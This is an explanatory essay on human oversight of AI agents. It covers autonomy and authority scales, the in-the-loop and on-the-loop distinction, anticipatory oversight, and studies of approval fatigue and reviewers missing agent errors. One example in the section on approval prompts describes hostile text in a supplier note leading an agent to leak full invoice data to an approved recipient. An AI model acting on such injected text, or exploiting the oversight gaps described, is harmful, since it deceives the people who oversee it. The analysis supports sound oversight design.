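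IMDA credits the distinction to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025). Larsen's article about that white paper, *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* (2025), describes autonomy and authority (the Forum's term for permissions and system access) as design choices, not fixed properties of a system. Larsen rates a robot vacuum cleaner as medium in autonomy but low in authority, and argues that a personal assistant with access to several systems needs much closer scrutiny.

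The table places these two systems on both scales along with three others. Its last column records whether a person must approve each action.

| System | Action space | Discretion | Approval for each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summarizer | Very small: reads a transcript and returns text | Low: decides what to include | Nothing to approve |
| Monthly payroll script | Wide: can pay every employee from the company's account | Almost none: repeats the same steps | No |
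| Robot vacuum cleaner | Small: moves around one home and cleans the floor | Medium: finds its way around obstacles | No |
| Coding agent in a sealed test environment | Almost none outside the environment | High: chooses what to write, run and delete | No |
| Personal assistant with email, files and payments | Wide: can contact people and spend money | High: plans its own steps | Depends on the settings |

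The payroll script may contain no AI. It makes no choices beyond those its programmer wrote into it, but a wrong figure in its input could make it pay hundreds of people the wrong amount. The coding agent might invent an absurd plan and delete every file it can find, but the testers would then restore the environment from a copy. The coding agent would still rank as far more worrying than the script on a scale that measured only discretion.

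IMDA treats risk as a function of how likely something is to go wrong and how severe the result would be. It treats the scope of an agent's actions as a factor in severity and the agent's autonomy as a factor in likelihood. In the simplest version, the expected loss is the probability of failure multiplied by its cost. Suppose the payroll script fails once in 10,000 runs and each failure costs $2 million. Its expected loss is $200 per run. If the sealed agent ruins its environment once in five runs and restoring it costs $1, its expected loss is 20 cents per run. These invented figures show how a very predictable system can carry more risk than an erratic one.

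The two scales are partly linked, though. IMDA lists access to external systems under both severity and likelihood, because the connection that lets an agent cause harm elsewhere also exposes it to hostile text. Similarly, a tool that operates a whole computer lets the agent do many more things and gives it many more ways to do each of them.

IMDA's idea of autonomy also combines how much freedom the agent's instructions allow with how often a person must approve its actions. These can vary independently. An agent might be free to devise any plan but need approval for every step, while the payroll script has no such freedom and needs nobody's approval. Approval needs a separate column because it cannot be inferred from the other two.

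### A line for each action

The usual objection to a single scale is that it combines several properties into one number. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes a scale on which a level 1 system can conduct a single automated task, a level 2 system can conduct a range of them, and a level 5 system can perform all tasks without oversight or control. The lower levels are defined by the number of tasks, but level 5 is also defined by the absence of supervision. A payroll script that does one task fits the description of level 1, yet it also runs unsupervised, which is the most worrying feature of level 5.

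Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have also criticised these frameworks. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports on a journal's special issue, which opens with a paper by David Kaber about the assumptions behind the frameworks.

The numbers are also easy to misread, because they don't carry over from one scale to another. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, level 5 means that the computer needs approval. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it means that the user can only watch, and on SAE International's, that the car can drive anywhere. The names can mislead too. Level 2 on a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, also in the compendium, is "AI as a consultant", and the AI takes a substantive role only when a person calls on it. At level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant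 and the AI leads.

Ranking systems by level of autonomy can also lead readers to assume that everyone should aim for the highest level. According to the compendium, Morris and colleagues link higher levels of autonomy to progress in AI capabilities. A company that views its own agent this way may think that requiring approval means it has fallen behind, when the requirement may simply suit the work.

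Some designers of these scales reject that reading. SAE International describes its levels as "descriptive rather than normative" and adds that they imply no order in which products will reach the market. Feng and colleagues write that "more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent". These warnings help, but a numbered list that ends in "full automation" still looks like a list of stages to complete.

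This problem matters in practice when organisations use levels to decide how strictly to control their agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. That is reasonable when the agents have similar powers, but an organisation that ignored differences in power would control an unsupervised calculator more strictly than an agent that can wire money after one click of approval.

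A ladder can still usefully mark where approval stops being necessary, even if it is bad for other purposes. The scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) marks this point explicitly. At level A1, a system can analyse and recommend but cannot itself cause a consequential effect. At A2, it can take a consequential action only after a person approves or it receives an equivalent external confirmation. At A3, it acts alone within set bounds, and at A4 it can also delegate limited authority to others. The scale defines these levels separately from the actions a system is permitted to take part in, which keeps the need for approval distinct from the size of the action space.

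A manager can tell from the step between A2 and A3 whether an action will wait for a decision from outside the agent, but not how much safer that decision makes the action. Feng and colleagues imagine two agents, one that can earn money by itself and one that needs a user's approval to do so. The two pose similar risks if the user can give that approval with a simple yes, but a safety test might rate the second agent as less dangerous because it fails when working alone.

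Whether a person must approve an action separates suggesting from acting for that one action, but a whole system can fall anywhere on a scale between the two. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

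For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it, with no engineer involved. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software. No single level describes this agent, and SAE International similarly notes that one car can operate at different levels depending on which features the driver has switched on.

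For any one request at Dayos, however, an engineer either has to approve the action or does not. The difficulty is deciding which kind of request it is. Dayos puts "access requests" in the automatic tier and "permission modifications" in the tier the agent may not act on, and an employee who asks to see a restricted folder could be making either. The agent itself reads each ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. A reviewer later audits a sample of the automatic cases, including the agent's reasons for classifying them, but the employee may already have opened the folder by then.

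## What in the loop and on the loop mean

The Dayos engineer who approves a repair is in the loop. The reviewer who audits an opened folder afterwards is harder to classify, partly because the usual terms come from a debate about armed robots that was mainly about who fires.

"The loop" is the OODA loop, short for observe, orient, decide and act, a military model of how people make decisions in combat. *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) projected that computers would take part in every step and, by 2047, complete the whole loop in millionths or billionths of a second. Humans would increasingly "no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", monitoring how the aircraft carried out certain decisions.

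The planners said political and military leaders would first have to settle the legal and ethical questions of letting machines kill, including who would be responsible for mistakes. If the leaders agreed to allow it, commanders would choose how much autonomy an aircraft had on each type of mission, much as they set rules of engagement for people. A human could still override the aircraft instantly, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so in time if it decides in a microsecond.

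*Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, divides robotic weapons into three types. In-the-loop weapons can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". On-the-loop weapons can do so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions". Out-of-the-loop weapons can do so "without any human input or interaction".

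In 2013, Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* repeated that some weapons technically have a human on the loop but are effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision is so limited. It also asked whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would satisfy the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The C-RAM is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Peter W. Singer, a robotic warfare expert quoted by Human Rights Watch, says that the operator has half a second to override the system, and that few operators will challenge what they see as the machine's better judgement. He concludes that people contribute to its decisions mainly when they program it.

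The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons uses different terms, such as "semi-autonomous" and "human-supervised". According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop" and does not require US weapons to have one. Yet Human Rights Watch had read the same policy as recognising a basic requirement for a human "in the loop" in decisions to use lethal force.

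*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the use of "in the loop" for AI agents to three other fields: aviation, where the person prevents accidents; weapons policy, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help train the model. A clerk who answers an agent's approval prompt might be doing all three. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that computer scientists use the phrase both for someone who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override an automated hiring recommendation.

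### What happens if the person does nothing?

The two positions differ in what happens if the person does nothing. The action goes ahead if they are on the loop, but not if they are in the loop.

Baum and Laux ground this test in cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without them. A person is on the loop if the process produces a result by default, but they can step in to prevent or change it. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the change from in the loop to on the loop comes between levels 5 and 6. Baum and Laux think the scale misleadingly makes this change look like one more step towards autonomy.

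The table applies the test to the $8,400 invoice.

| Arrangement | If the clerk does nothing | The clerk's position for this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt with no time limit | The agent waits and the company pays nobody | In the loop |
| Approval prompt that counts silence as a yes after ten minutes | The company pays | On the loop |
| Dashboard with a stop button that works until the bank completes the transfer | The company pays | On the loop |
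| Weekly review of completed payments | The company has already paid | Out of the loop |

The prompts in the first two rows could look identical on screen, so a buyer would have to find out what the software does when nobody answers.

Baum and Laux would instead classify the weekly review as "asynchronous" on-the-loop control, because the reviewer can still correct how the agent handles later invoices. That describes the Dayos reviewer well, but such a reviewer cannot stop the payment or close the folder in time. It is therefore clearer to say the reviewer is out of the loop for the individual action but has some control over the process.

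As at Dayos, whether the clerk is in the loop also depends on the action. If the company requires approval for payments but not for edits to supplier records, the clerk is in the loop for `create_payment` and may be out of the loop for `update_supplier`. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before the driver could react. This car has a human in the loop only for lane changes.

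Requiring approval protects people from actions the system should not take, but it can make them less safe when the danger comes from failing to act. If the clerk ignores a prompt about a genuine invoice, the supplier goes unpaid. The operator of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence system is also in the loop and, according to Human Rights Watch, must decide almost immediately whether to give the command to fire. If the operator hesitates, an incoming rocket may land.

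The test shows whether a person is in or on the loop, but not how well they do the job. A clerk who approves every payment without reading it is still in the loop, because the payments would stop if the clerk stopped approving them. Baum and Laux argue that an attentive person on the loop may provide better oversight than an inattentive one in it. Someone who watches a good payment go through is still useful if they would have stopped a bad one.

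### Enough time to stop the action

To stop a harmful action, a person on the loop has to notice it, decide that it is wrong and stop it, all before the harm becomes irreversible:

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop) < *t*(irreversible)

Suppose the bank can cancel a transfer for 30 minutes. The clerk needs ten minutes to phone the supplier and five to reach the bank, which leaves 15 minutes to notice the payment. If the clerk checks the dashboard once an hour and payments go out at random times, the clerk will see only a quarter of them soon enough. Checking every 15 minutes would be enough for all of them, as long as the clerk recognises a suspicious payment at first sight. If the bank completes transfers in ten seconds, the stop button is useless for a payment already sent, however often the clerk checks.

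If the payment needed the same clerk's approval, the clerk could take all afternoon to phone the supplier. The payment would be late, but the money would still be in the company's account. Approval is therefore most valuable for actions that are quick to take and hard to undo. On-the-loop control suits slow or reversible actions, such as drafting a long report or moving files to a folder from which anyone can restore them.

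Harm can also build up before anyone understands what is happening, as it did in 2012 at Knight Capital, a large American broker that was using ordinary trading software rather than an AI agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case against the firm with an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The firm neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

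Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched the old code on. The old code originally stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares and didn't retest the old code, which could then continue indefinitely.

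When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, more than $10 million for each of those minutes.

People at Knight had several chances to notice the problem. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building in one account. But their monitoring tool raised no alarms and did not display the account's $2 million limit, so users had to know it already. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy.

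Deciding what to do was harder. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unexpected ones came from. Knight had no emergency procedure, and the SEC found that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old code then started running on those servers too, and the losses grew.

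Knight therefore had people on the loop, and they noticed something wrong almost at once, but they could not understand the problem and stop it in time. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control, and Knight's staff lacked even clear instructions for using theirs.

An SEC rule required Knight to have automatic controls that would block orders once the firm passed a preset financial limit, so faster reactions from its staff would not have been enough. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but no similar control checked this program's orders against a limit for the whole firm. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

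### Enough attention to review it

A company can also give its staff enough time to stop any one action but more actions than they can review. Suppose one person supervises ten agents, each taking 60 actions an hour, and needs 20 seconds to review an action. The agents take 600 actions an hour, which require 12,000 seconds of review. An hour has only 3,600 seconds, so the person can review at most 180 actions, or 30%, even without taking a break or investigating anything.

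Twenty seconds may be enough to see that an agent has opened the right file, but not to phone a supplier. At two minutes per action, the same person could check only 5% of the actions.

Overload has different effects in the two positions. If the person is in the loop, every action needs approval, so the agents have to wait, and each completes about 18 actions an hour instead of 60. The company loses most of the speed it wanted, and the reviewer comes under pressure to approve each action in six seconds. If the person is on the loop, the agents continue at full speed and 420 actions an hour go ahead unreviewed. The delays are obvious to everyone, but the company may not notice the missing reviews until something goes wrong.

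*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer and more complex tasks. It recommends concentrating human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Deployers would combine approval for some actions with live monitoring, batch reviews and help from other AI systems. They could relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

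This can make the reviewer's workload manageable. If only one action in 20 needs a person's judgement, the ten agents produce 30 such actions an hour, and the reviewer has two minutes for each. But somebody must first decide which actions need review, and may overlook edits to supplier records.

When an agent batches its actions, the reviewer's role depends on whether the batch can go out without approval. If the agent prepares a day's payments and sends them at five o'clock whether or not anyone has looked, the reviewer is on the loop. If the agent holds the payments until the reviewer releases them, the reviewer is in the loop, even if they approve 200 invoices with one click.

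### Oversight exercised in advance

As a company uses more agents, it relies less on watching them and more on the limits it sets before they start. In September 2026, Baum, Kiener and colleagues argued in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the usual in-the-loop and on-the-loop models of control do not fit agents well. Those models come from systems with identifiable points where a person can intervene. An agent may instead take a stream of small actions that are each nearly harmless but together have serious effects.

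One example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and turns down unimportant requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If the researcher had to approve each one, there would be little point in having the agent. But if she only looked at overall statistics occasionally, she could miss what matters to her.

Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a sensible reason, such as a clash with another appointment or short notice. By Friday, most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask late and journalists book early. The researcher cares about supervising students and would object to the pattern, but she might have approved each refusal if the agent had asked.

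Baum and colleagues therefore want her to set out a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should consider, and when it must hand a decision back to her. The agent works within that agenda. Afterwards, she reviews what it did, finds that she forgot to mention students, and changes the agenda for the following week.

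The proposal borrows from older ideas about supervising machines and people. Sheridan, one of the engineers behind the ten levels, divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Baum and colleagues shift most of the effort from monitoring to the planning and teaching beforehand and the learning afterwards. Managers often delegate in a similar way, by setting goals and later judging the results. But an employee picks up much of what a manager wants from training, conversation and working in the same organisation. Baum and colleagues think people must spell out these expectations for an agent, because it may not pick them up in the same ways.

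Researchers have not settled on a name for this position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance as "over the loop". In their March paper, Baum and Laux instead treat control through preset limits as a form of on-the-loop control, but acknowledge that it differs in kind from watching and intervening.

The inaction test suggests why the older terms fit badly. While the researcher is asleep, the agent declines a meeting, as her agenda allows. She is not in the loop, because the agent did not need her approval, and she is not on the loop in the usual sense, because she was in no position to stop it. She is out of the loop for that refusal, yet she helped determine it by writing the agenda. If the agent encounters a decision that she reserved for herself, it waits until morning and she is in the loop.

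### Do limits count as oversight?

A company could call almost any setting "anticipatory oversight". Somebody chose the agent's tools and permissions, so on a loose definition every agent has a human overseer, even an agent that nobody has checked since it was installed.

Baum and Laux propose that setting limits counts as a form of human control only if the limits apply to a system in operation, suit its particular use, and can be revised in light of how it behaves. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is part of its design. By this standard, a spending limit that the company cannot change is not oversight. A limit that the company could change but never checks may formally meet these conditions, but it fails Baum and Laux's separate requirement that a human overseer be prepared to monitor the system and intervene.

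Sometimes limits set in advance are the only control that could work. A driver cannot approve emergency braking in time, but may be able to adjust the system's sensitivity within a legal range. The Department of Defense's updated directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), also sets limits in advance for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They must complete an attack within a time frame and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or seek further input from an operator.

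Software can enforce limits at three in the morning and on the ten-thousandth action, when a person would be tired, but somebody has to foresee the problem. If the company requires approval only for payments above $10,000, the thief's invoice for $8,400 goes through. Either a lower threshold or a rule about changed bank details would catch it, and the rule about bank details would also catch a theft of $800.

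Reviewing the results helps only with later actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that over-the-loop control works at large scale but detects harm to individuals late. That delay may be acceptable for declined meetings, which the researcher can rebook with an apology, but it is much less acceptable for payments and even less so for weapons.

Attention is also scarce at the review stage. Someone who could not check 600 actions an hour while the agents worked cannot read them all afterwards at 20 seconds each. They have to look for patterns, so the records must make patterns visible. Baum and colleagues say that a system fails this requirement if it produces a million justifications that no human can read, even if every one is correct. They also want people to be able to express exceptions and competing reasons in the agenda, and want changes to reach the agent before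 it repeats the mistake.

Baum and colleagues concede that their approach could create an illusion of control. A company could write a detailed agenda, hold regular reviews and file the minutes without changing anything the agent does. They believe their requirements make this pretence easier to recognise, but not that they prevent it. If a high-risk system cannot meet the requirements, they recommend postponing its use. They think the record of deployed agents suggests the requirements are not yet met in practice.

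They also do not propose abandoning approval and monitoring. The agenda determines when the agent must call on a person, so setting limits can replace oversight of routine actions while people still oversee others. For the invoice, the company could make the payment software hold any transfer to a newly changed account until the clerk has phoned the supplier and released it. Somebody would set that limit months before the thief's email arrived, but it would put the clerk back in the loop for the one payment that needed a phone call.

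## How well people catch errors when they approve or monitor

Holding the suspicious payment protects the company only if the clerk then makes the phone call. Researchers studied this kind of problem in cockpits and industrial control rooms decades before AI agents existed. One of their oldest findings is that people are bad at supervising machines that rarely fail.

### Why reliable machines are hard to supervise

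The classic account is *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to notice when the automation goes wrong. That person no longer does the job every day, so their skill fades and they lose track of what the system is doing. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents and argue that the more an agent can do, the less prepared its user is to step in when it matters most. Bainbridge also noted that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.

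People also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. A clerk might have the old and new account numbers side by side on the screen and still approve the payment because the agent marked the invoice as matched. More information would not necessarily help, since the mismatch is already on the clerk's screen.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on automation in a meta-analysis. They ranked systems using Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, which run from gathering information to carrying out an action. A system ranked higher if it took over a later stage or did more of the work within a stage. They then looked at how four things changed as automation increased: performance in normal operation, performance after a failure, workload, and people's understanding of the situation.

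More automation improved performance under normal conditions and, less consistently, reduced workload. But people coped worse when the automation failed, and they understood less of what was going on. These problems were most likely to appear when a system went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

That boundary comes before the line between suggesting and acting. A copilot that fills in a payment form has already chosen an action, even if a clerk must still submit it. None of the 18 experiments involved language models, but if the finding carries over to them, a company's staff may become somewhat worse at catching errors even before any system is allowed to make payments. Requiring a person to approve each payment would not restore that ability, because the person would still be judging a choice made by someone or something else.

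### Approving one action at a time

The largest body of data on approval prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That does not prove they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous. The share of dangerous prompts that users refuse is a more useful measure.

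Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were taking part in a coding study in a test environment and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

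The testers also got worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The automated check performed equally well however long the session lasted.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. The other figures in this table are derived from those numbers.

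| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked the command** | 137 | 800 |
| **Check allowed the command** | 6 | 110 |

Using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, so human approval added almost nothing. Even with both, 110 dangerous commands would have got through.

The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product and has a commercial interest in users interrupting its agent less. The testers were also not working on their own projects. Paid testers have little reason to protect files in a test environment and may assume that the researchers have made it safe, so people guarding their own work might refuse more often. Low stakes don't explain the fall from 17% to 5% as easily, though testers who answered more than 50 prompts may have differed from the others in some way.

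In independent experiments, people caught more errors but still missed many. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The table compares the people in each study who had to approve every action through an ordinary prompt.

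| Who approved | How common bad requests were | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers of a coding agent | One per session | 14% |
| 34 people supervising a simulated day | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| 20 volunteers reviewing office tasks | 6 of 12 | 45% |

These studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is how often the requests were bad. A person who sees a bad request every two or three prompts has good reason to keep checking. At work, most requests are harmless, and Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare. The 45% and 60% figures may be too optimistic for an accounts department where almost every invoice is genuine.

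Some of the approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call they had not requested but may have welcomed. It is harder to explain why 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, or why 12 let it read their private messages.

Many people avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve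 its own actions.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. If a clerk approves 300 payments in a row, the company cannot tell from the approvals alone whether the clerk has come to trust the agent or just wants to finish work. A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence for removing the prompt.

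### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive person cannot catch an error that the approval prompt does not show. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, similar to the company's invoice, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

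To test whether better prompts would help, the researchers assigned 20 volunteers to each of four versions. Each group judged 120 unsafe and 120 safe requests in total.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
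| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with related steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more of the facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped further, but the difference between the last two versions was small enough to be due to chance. When errors depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of those two versions.

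Better prompts also take longer to read. At these speeds, one person could answer about 220 of the shortest prompts in an hour, or about 108 of the most detailed. A company that wants approvers to catch errors therefore has to ask for fewer approvals. For the $8,400 payment, a useful prompt would show that the agent changed the supplier's account number ten minutes earlier because of an email.

The fullest version also depends on software that correctly traces where the file came from. In a separate test, the researchers' tracking software detected 89% of the violations. If it missed one in actual use, the reviewer would get a reassuring summary, which might be worse than no summary.

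One way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people set rules in advance. Yan tested this with 35 participants, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but these participants stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who were asked to approve each action individually.

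Careless "allow" rules caused few of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. It is unclear why these participants were more lenient than people who had set no rules, and the comparison is weakened because Yan added participants only to this group late in recruitment. The participants felt as much in control as everyone else, so a satisfaction survey would not show a company that its rules were failing.

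A third group in the same study received prompts only when an automated reviewer referred an action to them. The reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not visibly make people stricter. This suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem, although a day with 18 prompts may be too short to cause much fatigue.

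### Approving a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. People make most of the planning decisions in these sessions and leave most of the execution to the agent, so they probably have stronger views on a plan than on one command. Plans are also written in ordinary language and appear far less often than requests for single actions.

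The 39% measures how often people object, not how often they are right. A user may reject a sound plan because they changed their mind or prefer another approach. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were faulty or how many faulty plans users accepted.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an independent experiment, reports less favorable results. In it, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Some could edit the agent's plan before it began, some could correct the agent at each step, some could do both and some could do neither. The researchers knew which plans were good.

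Participants tended to trust every plan and found it hard to recognise the bad ones. On the three tasks with imperfect plans, their trust matched the plan's actual quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and group. On the tasks with good plans, it matched in 75% to 97% of cases.

Letting people edit the agent's plans helped in one case and did harm in others. It helped with a task where the agent had put two transactions into a single step and then carried out only one. Nobody succeeded at that task without editing the plan, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it succeeded. But when the plan already had a perfect score of 5, editing lowered the average to between 4.3 and 4.8. A company that adds a plan review should therefore expect some staff to break plans that would have worked.

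In another task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose a travel itinerary that did not match the request. People who could step in during execution succeeded only 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who could not. This was the only task where stepping in clearly improved the result.

Developers often overlook this gap between plan and execution. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. When checking an agent's output, many of the developers treated its plan as a faithful account of what it had done. With the $8,400 invoice, the thief could still get the money even though the clerk was right to approve a plan to pay the supplier. Approving a plan can set the agent's task and limits, but a payment to a new account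 still needs a separate check.

### Watching the agent and checking its work

As people get used to agents, they tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the period from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 5% for new users.

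Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that requiring approval for every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The evidence fits that interpretation, but also others. People who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as the company acknowledges, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

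Not every interruption catches an error. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people stopped it because they already had what they needed. The study does not show how many errors passed without an interruption, so the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% does not establish that experienced users monitor well.

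The developers in the interviews did little monitoring. Most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Some had found that correcting an agent halfway through did not work, so they stopped it and started again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers were able to skip monitoring because they gave agents small tasks and checked the results afterwards.

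Supervising an agent can help people avoid harm when the danger is visible. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent as it used websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance with easily missed terms and conditions. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. But supervision was mentally tiring and narrowed their attention, so they sometimes avoided a trick without noticing it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a new way of showing an agent's actions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate.

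People also often miss errors when they check finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

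Participants were much better at recognising faulty code when the automatic checks failed and a comment explained why. These visible failures seem to have made them more vigilant only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results fit Bainbridge's concern that people stop looking when a system works.

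The time people spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though fixing a defect itself takes time. When they fixed the defect, they also spent more of their time without typing, possibly because they were reading and thinking. A manager who judges reviewers by how many clicks or comments they make could therefore reward the wrong people.

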